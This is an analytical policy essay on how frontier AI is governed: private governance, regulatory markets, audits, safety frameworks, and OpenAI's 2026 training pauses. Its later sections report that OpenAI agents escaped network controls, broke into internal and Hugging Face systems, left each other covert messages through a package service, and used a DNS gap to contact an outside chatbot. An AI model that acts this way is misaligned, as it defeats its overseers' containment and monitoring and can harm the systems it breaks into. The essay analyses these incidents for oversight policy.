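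The record of American tort law partly supports him. By the 1980s, expanded liability had caused such uncertainty that vaccine makers, day-care providers and even local governments struggled to buy insurance. Only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

Ball illustrates the problem by imagining a world of apes in which somebody discovers a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. If the seller had to pay for everything anyone later did with that intelligence, nobody would sell the water. He also compares AI developers to phone and electricity companies, which don't have to compensate victims when a customer commits fraud. But he notes that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under his plan, AI developers would get similar protection while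 choosing the body that sets their standards, whereas phone companies can't refuse the rules that accompany theirs.

Versions of private governance have gained political support. In August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill, sponsored by Fathom (2026), to encourage independent verification of AI safety. A month later, six companies signed a White House accord that combined internal controls with independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

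### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his inspiration from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a company their proposal would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019 and published an updated version in a law journal in 2026.

Their scheme requires every company in a regulated field to buy the services of a licensed private regulator, though the company can choose which one and can switch. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and, with the government's authorisation, can collect fines. Regulators compete on cost and efficiency but aren't supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because the government sets the required result and licenses only regulators that can achieve it.

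Hadfield and Clark designed this to solve two problems, which they call the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. The first is that governments lack the knowledge to turn general aims into technical requirements. The second is that when governments leave the details to industry, private engineers end up making political choices. Under one international standard for AI management, for instance, each business sets its own objectives, such as fairness, and assesses itself against them. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 to read fourteen AI standards, and the licence forbade them to share the texts.

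They don't object to private standards for screw threads or steam boilers, since everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode. But many choices about AI involve trade-offs on which people reasonably disagree. This criticism applies more to Ball's plan than to theirs, because his private bodies would decide for themselves what counts as safe enough.

| | Ball's private governance | Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets |
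| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a developer have to take part? | No | Yes |
| Why take part? | Protection from lawsuits over misuse | The law requires it |
| What does the government decide? | Whether a private body is competent and independent | What results regulators must achieve, and whether they do |
| Who works out the technical standards? | Private bodies | Private regulators |
| What happens to a lax body? | It loses its licence, and its clients lose their protection | The government restricts, suspends or revokes its licence |

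Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons to show how a market for frontier models might work. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts grants the licences, and might require methods that give high confidence that even state-of-the-art attackers couldn't use the model to get meaningful help with certain toxins. The panel also defines "high confidence", and refines the definition as it learns from the companies it licenses.

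This example shows a weakness in the scheme. A government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it can't wait to count biological attacks, so the panel has to judge the quality of the tests. That takes the expertise that governments are assumed to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more technical staff of their own.

They also warn that an industry with only two or three companies may be too small to support several competing regulators, and frontier AI is close to that. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market, raises the related problem that AI companies might buy the start-ups that regulate them.

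Hadfield and Clark give two examples of private checking that failed badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and had far too little money to supervise it properly. Hadfield and Clark conclude that regulatory markets work only if the government is willing to regulate the private regulators.

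### Public institutes that persuade

Governments therefore need technical skill even if private bodies do most of the checking. Supporters of public institutes think the institutes can also use this skill to do much of the steering, without the power to give orders.

The British AI Security Institute explained its version of this approach on 12 October 2026. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute wrote that AI had advanced faster than several practices for managing its risks. It set out the new practices it considered most urgent and offered to help developers establish them. It did not seek to make them compulsory, but said best practice "could later inform formal technical standards".

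This is orchestration in Abbott and colleagues' sense. The institute tests a model, tells the developer what it found and suggests improvements. Its findings can then inform advice for the whole industry. In April, a minister's written answer to Parliament put the number of models tested at more than 30 (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says this work has strengthened safeguards in real systems and helped companies decide how to release their models.

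Those claims come from the government that pays for the institute, and neither document names a decision that a company changed. The institute's influence on other testers is easier to see. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted its evaluation tools, and that ten other countries have set up similar organisations.

A testing institute might want to avoid having legal powers because they could discourage developers from sharing test results. Suppose a developer's unfinished model does alarmingly well on a test of hacking skills. If the institute can only give advice, the developer risks little by sharing the result and may get help from people with classified knowledge of real attackers. If the institute could also delay the release or impose a fine, the same result would be evidence against the company. Its lawyers would want to see the result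 before the institute did, and its researchers might stop running tests that could create an awkward record.

A law can also force a company to hand over a model more easily than it can force engineers to help testers. Without that help, testers could seriously underestimate what the model can do.

Ball makes a similar argument for private bodies. He writes that companies won't share sensitive information if an aggressive regulator, possibly a different one from the one they gave it to, might use it against them. This is a problem for a public institute because, even if it gives up its own claim to legal powers, it can't promise that the rest of the government will never use what it learns.

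Britain has another reason for restraint. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls for legislation but acknowledges that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, largely beyond the reach of British law. If Parliament demanded access before release, a developer might launch its model late in Britain, or not at all. The European Union has more bargaining power because its market is much larger.

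Supporters also think that governments don't yet know enough to write good rules. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that effective regulation would require a better understanding of the technology. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a lack of consensus on which risks are most pressing and great uncertainty about how to evaluate future systems. It opposes turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator, arguing that this would threaten the institute's standing as a trusted technical body.

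But the Tony Blair Institute also wants a well-designed AI bill. The case for keeping legal powers away from the testers therefore still allows Parliament to give those powers to a separate regulator, although developers might then worry about how much the testers tell it.

It is hard to know how much the institute's restraint has helped it gain access. Its access came under threat in the autumn of 2026 even though it had no legal powers for developers to fear, so restraint evidently does not guarantee access. Restraint may still help, since developers might have cooperated less from the beginning with an institute that had such powers.

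### Persuasion backed by law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, agrees that voluntary cooperation made the AI Security Institute's work possible. But it objects that cooperation can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and public testers disagree about whether a model is safe. Persuasion is weakest in such disagreements. A developer that shares the testers' concerns will probably act anyway, but one that doesn't can release the model despite their advice.

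The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Five limit what outsiders can find out. Britain has no legal right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no required safety evidence before release, no compulsory incident reporting and too little protection for whistleblowers. Three more limit what anyone can do with that information. Britain has not defined which risks are acceptable, cannot halt a dangerous deployment and has inadequate means of compensating people for harm. The other two are weak controls on training and internal use, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

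To cover these internal risks, a right of access would need to begin well before release, because a company could use a powerful model in its own research for months before the public, or any tester who relies on public access, saw it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

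Giving testers access achieves little if the company can ignore what they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found few publicly documented responses to serious findings, and recommends formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up. A law might, for example, give a developer a deadline to explain what it will do about a serious finding, and require someone to check that the developer does it. The developer would still be free to disagree unless a public body also had the power to stop a release.

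The committee also argues on democratic grounds that a government answerable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. Hadfield and Clark would agree, though they would leave more of the technical work to private regulators. For now the committee can only recommend this, because the British government is free to reject its advice.

### What an audit could establish

Independent audit is the part of this programme designed in the most detail. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a rigorous outside check on whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and its practices meet relevant standards. Auditors need secure access to non-public information. An ordinary evaluation might show that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack. An audit could also examine whether the company protects the model's weights from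 theft and whether managers followed their own safety policy in deciding to release it.

The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company and interview staff, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it. They might need to study the model's internal workings, the training process, how the company allocates its computing power, and records of how it makes decisions. To protect trade secrets, only a few members of the audit team could view the most sensitive material, and they would do so at the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

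Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much trust they can place in an audit's conclusions:

- At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's word and look more broadly at its risks. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
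- At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at this level.
- At AAL-4, auditors would check continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company. This isn't yet possible either.

The levels would be useful to a legislator. If a law required only "an audit", a developer could choose a brief one and advertise the result. A law that named a level would make this harder. But even a law requiring AAL-2 would leave auditors partly dependent on the company's honesty, since only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception.

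An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when they no longer hold. They suggest deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, along with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring of whatever changes faster.

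Paying auditors is also a problem, because a company that pays for and chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* overlaps with more than one camp. It describes auditing as an addition to regulation, and it favours private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for expertise. Its many contributors, who did not necessarily endorse every claim, include Ball and people from METR, Apollo Research and Fathom. Supporters of private governance could use its assurance levels in a voluntary scheme, while people who want legal authority could write them into a statute. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the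 foundation for third-party audits* likens the future auditors of frontier models to financial accounting firms.

Compulsory audits could still turn out badly. Auditors are scarce, and the science of testing models is immature. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cautions that a poorly designed system could miss the most important risks, or protect companies more than people. The danger of protecting companies over people is greatest where a certificate also shields the company from lawsuits, as in Ball's plan.

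Some people think none of this goes far enough and want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost everything. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a public statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. In a British policy brief, the campaign group ControlAI proposes turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator that licenses frontier developers, partly because of the danger of uncontrolled superintelligence. If these campaigners are right about the danger, even a well-run audit of a company building superintelligence would give false comfort.

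### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how far to trust the state and how much risk to accept for the sake of new medicines or economic growth. Much of the rest depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

- **Do companies' safety frameworks constrain their decisions?** Self-government looks much better if a framework has made a company delay a model or pay for a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped. It looks worse if companies rewrite their frameworks when the rules become inconvenient.
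- **Do companies act on what outside evaluators find?** If they usually do, a legal duty to respond would add little. If they don't, giving evaluators more access will produce better reports without making models much safer.
- **Can public institutes keep their access without legal power?** The case for restraint depends on developers continuing to share unreleased models, even when the results might embarrass them or a government objects.
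- **Does legal pressure make voluntary promises hold?** People who want legal authority expect companies to keep more of their promises when breaking them could lead to a fine or a new law. Ball expects badly designed law to slow the industry down and give its opponents a place to lobby.
- **Who answers when something goes wrong?** A certified developer might escape a lawsuit, a private checker might lose only its licence, and an institute that can only advise can say that the decision was never its to make. Proposals for a coordinated emergency response also need somebody with the authority to act before anyone has settled who is to blame.

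## Do companies' safety frameworks constrain their decisions?

A company that publishes a frontier safety framework writes the rules, tests its own models against them, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the rules afterwards. Researchers have compared the texts of the frameworks in detail, but there is less evidence about how companies act. Some decisions can now be examined, because in 2026 Anthropic gave up a promise and OpenAI twice paused training.

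### How a framework should work

The core of a framework is an if-then rule linking a dangerous capability to a safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal version based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In this version, the company first sets a risk tolerance, the most harm it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. It then chooses one measure of how dangerous the model is and another of how well the safeguards work. If the danger passes a set threshold, the safeguards must reach a threshold too, or the company stops developing or deploying the model.

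Suppose a company will accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that its model causes a billion-dollar cyberattack. Its experts estimate that a model able to complete 60 per cent of a set of hard hacking tasks would exceed this risk unless filters blocked 99 per cent of attempts at misuse. The company could then adopt a rule that it will release a model that completes at least 60 per cent of the tasks only if the filters block at least 99 per cent of those attempts. Anyone who saw the test results could check whether the company had followed the rule.

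Real frameworks are much vaguer. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe". But the frameworks have similar parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, testing that doesn't underestimate the model's capabilities, a schedule for evaluations, oversight inside and outside the company, and a procedure for updating the policy.

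### A model crosses a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows where a company can adjust its own rule. It has two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

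Imagine that a half-trained OpenAI model breaks into a well-protected web browser during a test.

1. Staff compare the result with the threshold. One browser is not "many" systems, so they have to decide how many would be enough. OpenAI wrote the definition and can change it.
2. They run more tests. OpenAI chooses the tests, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and how to treat an unclear result.
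3. Engineers propose safeguards. OpenAI judges whether these reduce the risk "sufficiently".
4. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's top leadership can reject the recommendation, though a committee of the board oversees the decision.
5. If the safeguards fall short, work on the model has to wait. OpenAI decides which work is safe enough to continue and when the rest can restart.
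6. If a rival has already released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It has to announce the change, judge that this won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

Much of the flexibility in companies' safety frameworks is reasonable, because tests go out of date, and a company tied to an obsolete test would have to waste effort on it or ignore it. But when companies can change every part of a rule, outsiders have trouble telling a sensible revision from an excuse.

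xAI provides an awkward example. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. The final framework, published the next month, left those thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests and limits, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The sequence does not prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but thresholds that disappear once a model exceeds them can't have constrained that model.

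### What twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, safeguards and governance. A company got 0 per cent on a criterion its framework didn't mention and 100 per cent on one it addressed in an exemplary way. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency.

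Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI's at 33. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 per cent, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8. Six other companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published a framework.

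Anthropic's score of 34 per cent measures its written framework against a demanding standard that the researchers deliberately took from older industries. It isn't the share of its risks that Anthropic manages. A company could manage risk better than its framework suggests, or write an excellent framework and ignore it. The researchers also scored whether a process existed, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for a clear threshold that was far too high.

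A company that adopted, for each criterion, the best practice already in use at any of the twelve companies would score 54 per cent, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
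| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap suggests that practices spread poorly between companies. Companies have copied the idea and general layout of a framework, but often not the clauses that would make it harder to ignore. Ignorance can't explain much of this, because the frameworks are public. Technical difficulty can't explain much either, because the gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy other industries without new science. For example, only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

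The 54 per cent is probably a little too high, because scoring involves judgement and taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion will include some that were too generous. Some practices may also not suit a smaller developer. Even so, a large gap would remain after any reasonable correction. No company had yet written the clauses that would earn the other 46 points. Almost none of the frameworks, for instance, had a process for discovering kinds of risk that the company hadn't already listed.

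Weak safeguards can also spread between companies. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. If companies A and B each promise to match the other's precautions, one lapse by A allows B to relax, and A then only has to match B's lower standard. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this effect, but still lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when the rival does.

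The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard may achieve little once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that writes a particular kind of malware, blocking the same help in a second model mostly inconveniences the second model's customers. The argument is strongest when the rival's model really is as capable and as easy to obtain, and a company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to conclude that it is.

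### What became of the White House promises

In 2023, fifteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House, and Apple joined in 2024. The eight commitments included testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

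OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Apple scored 13, and the average was 53. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. This is worrying because a thief who copies the weights can remove a model's safeguards and run it without permission. But a zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to reveal their defences to thieves. Some signatories also mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

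The wording of the commitments also caused problems. Wang and colleagues had to turn promises such as "empowering trust and safety teams" into something they could check. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry's existing frontier, so it would never have applied to a company that always stayed slightly behind. The September version instead compared new models with each company's own best model.

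A company with a high score might have acted the same way without the promise, and the White House had set up no procedure for finding out. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did that they would not have done otherwise.

### What the Frontier Model Forum adds

The six highest scorers in the White House study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60 per cent. Companies that signed early also tended to do better. These are nearly the same finding, because the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were the six Forum members and Inflection. The data therefore can't separate the effect of joining the Forum from whatever made a company sign early.

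Selection probably explains much of the pattern, because the members are large companies with staff to write safety reports, reputations to protect and models that attract attention from governments. Amazon and Meta had already made their White House commitments before they joined the Forum in 2024. The scoring may also favour members slightly, since membership could help a company satisfy the two of the 30 indicators that concern a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information.

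The Forum could still have had some influence. All five companies with any public evidence of protecting their weights were members, and security staff at rival companies may well learn from each other in private. Meta, the remaining member, scored zero, but it was publishing the weights of its leading models at the time, so it had less reason to guard them. A better test would look at Amazon and Meta before and after they joined and compare them with similar companies that never did, but a single set of scores from the end of 2024 doesn't allow this.

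In the comparison of safety frameworks, Forum members' scores range from 18 per cent for Amazon and Microsoft to 34 per cent for Anthropic. If comparing practices at the Forum led members to adopt the best ones, their frameworks should be more alike. The Forum may help with work that never appears in a public policy, but it has not brought the policies close together.

### Do rankings change anything?

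Public grades are another way to steer companies without having authority over them. A bad grade might embarrass a company in front of recruits, customers or regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in July 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, which came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed.

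| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The grades combine measures as different as watermarks and military contracts. They also partly reflect the views of the Future of Life Institute, since the indicators include whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement on superintelligence and answered the institute's survey. Stelling and colleagues, who studied only the frameworks, scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments, while the index ranks Google DeepMind higher.

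It is hard to find a company that changed a safety practice because of a ranking. Meta is the best candidate, since it rose from sixth place to fourth and published a fuller framework. But the institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and those deadlines are at least as plausible a cause as the ranking. The survey did get five companies to disclose information, but that is a much smaller effect than changing how they train or release a model.

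Stelling and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Their detailed suggestions for each company also make a response easier to trace than a letter grade does. If a company adopted a suggested clause and cited the study as its reason, that would be good evidence of the study's influence. For now, rankings are useful for finding weaknesses but are only nominally a tool for changing conduct.

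### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in the third version, published in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace, while the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, since customers could move to competitors' models if Anthropic alone stopped for a year.

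But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. A commitment to pause alone is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage to its rivals, since it needs no commitment to stop when everyone else is stopping. The promise arguably made more sense while Anthropic could hope that rivals and governments would adopt the same rule, but the slow spread of good clauses among the twelve frameworks suggests that this hope was too optimistic.

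The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some made them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. The reviewers still gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, and the company's overall grade stayed at C+. A ranking puts little pressure on the leader to keep a burdensome promise when its nearest competitors are also giving theirs up.

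In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for some kind of collective slowdown or pause. Their support depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify. Conditional promises can work, as they do in arms control, but the parties need to know what triggers them and who checks. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes.

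When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said its own commitment to scaling safely had not changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. If that is right, Anthropic had no reason to pause, but the good behaviour of its current models does not resolve its critics' objection to the loss of a promise about future ones.

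The criticism intensified sharply on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". As The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers also cited the February change. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted the same remedy. The statement may damage Anthropic's reputation, but it is too early to tell whether that will affect the company's policy.

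### Why OpenAI stopped training

OpenAI's record in 2026 offers a better test of a framework, because the company published its reasons for several expensive decisions. The trouble began in July during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, when OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents wrote files to an internal service for managing software packages so that supposedly separate agents could leave each other messages, and they also reached the internet through it, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

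OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. The *Preparedness Framework* did not clearly require this. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and it had not yet rated any model Critical, the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development.

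A framework threshold did prompt a decision the following month. OpenAI was testing Astra, a more capable model that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown.

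This is the clearest public case of a framework constraining the company that wrote it. OpenAI applied a rule it had written earlier, acted before it was certain the model had crossed the threshold, and accepted a delay. The break-in makes the cause less certain, since a company that had just lost control of some agents might have tightened security around a stronger model anyway. But OpenAI applied the strictest controls to Astra and to cyber work in particular, which fits a response to the threshold better than a general reaction to the break-in.

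The broader training pause had a different main cause, the break-in. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks. The company gave both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as background. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) tied the halt more directly to the break-in. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, judged its safeguards good enough for release, and, on 28 August, restarted a large training run it had held back.

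Another incident caused the September pause. On 20 September, an agent on a training task involving search found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, also noted that the company had recently disclosed other misconduct by its agents, including unauthorised access to government websites.

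Near the end of that pause, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI based the decision on test results before release, as a safety framework is supposed to encourage, but did not mention a particular threshold in its brief explanation. Political pressure may also have played a part, since the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

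| Time in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that lacked stricter controls | Critical threshold in the framework |
| August | Halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Break-in, with Astra's possible rating as a further reason |
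| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | An agent's access to the internet |
| 28 September | Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | Concern about unauthorised behaviour |

The incidents exposed a gap in the framework. Its thresholds are based on what a model can do, but both incidents also depended on what the models tried to do and how well OpenAI had contained them. A model below the Critical threshold can do serious damage if nobody has secured the system around it. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

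These decisions also required sacrifices, which makes them more credible than a general promise of caution. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored every training run that gave models access to tools. This accident changed daily practice more than two and a half years of having a framework had.

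### The rules OpenAI wrote afterwards

OpenAI has since turned some of these reactions into standing rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A full safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because AI developers can't yet make such arguments as rigorously as engineers in aviation or nuclear power do.

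OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, since it doesn't trust training alone to make a model behave. When staff use the model, it may have access to the internet, company messages and source code, so its own behaviour matters much more. After release, the company also looks for harmful patterns across users' accounts. Because the review applies at each change of stage, it could catch dangerous behaviour in a model whose capabilities fall below the framework's highest threshold.

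Frontier training now runs without internet access. A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the Control Room fails. According to 日本時事新聞, the shutdown works even if individual researchers haven't built a stop function into their programs.

However, the Control Room solves only part of the September problem, because it can quickly carry out an order to stop but can't make people give the order sooner. Monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August it had announced that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. If the September alert fell under that rule, staff missed the deadline.

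The new rules still leave the main judgements with OpenAI. The company can stop training or cancel a release if the safety evidence falls short, but it decides how much evidence is enough. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This policy has had some effect, since OpenAI has already published several embarrassing incidents under it. For its most capable models, the company also gives outside testers a chance to find problems and object before public release.

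## Do outside evaluations change what companies do?

OpenAI gives outside testers a chance to object before it releases its most capable models, but it doesn't have to agree with them. Most third-party evaluators can likewise report a dangerous flaw but can't make the developer fix it. Even so, companies are relying on them more. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with evaluators, and the White House accord of September 2026 included a promise of independent audits.

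### What companies ask evaluators to do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use outside evaluators. It groups the work under confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own work. Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for automating AI research. The evaluator can rerun those tests, check whether they measure the right ability, or examine the whole argument from the results to the decision to release. Reruns sometimes reveal scoring errors or show that slightly rewording a prompt changes the result.

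In robustness work, evaluators use their own methods. METR has tasks that measure how well AI agents can do AI research, and Apollo Research has techniques for detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. Red-teamers try to break through a model's safeguards.

Supplementation is closer to ordinary contracting. A company with too few biologists might hire some to design a test for its own staff to use.

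A long list of outside partners in a system card (some companies' term for a model card) can therefore mislead. Supplementation may improve the company's tests, but it doesn't give the public a second opinion on whether the model is safe. The Forum also lets the developer decide when to invite evaluators and how deeply they look. An evaluator worried about some other danger has to persuade the company first.

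### Access and time

An evaluation before release usually runs roughly like this:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on confidentiality, security and publication.
2. The company opens access to an early version of the model, normally over the internet, so the model never leaves its servers.
3. The evaluator runs its tests, sometimes on several versions.
4. The evaluator sends its first findings to the company, which may try to reproduce them.
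5. The company summarises the findings in its system card. It may let the evaluator check the summary for errors.
6. The evaluator publishes its own report, if the agreement allows it.

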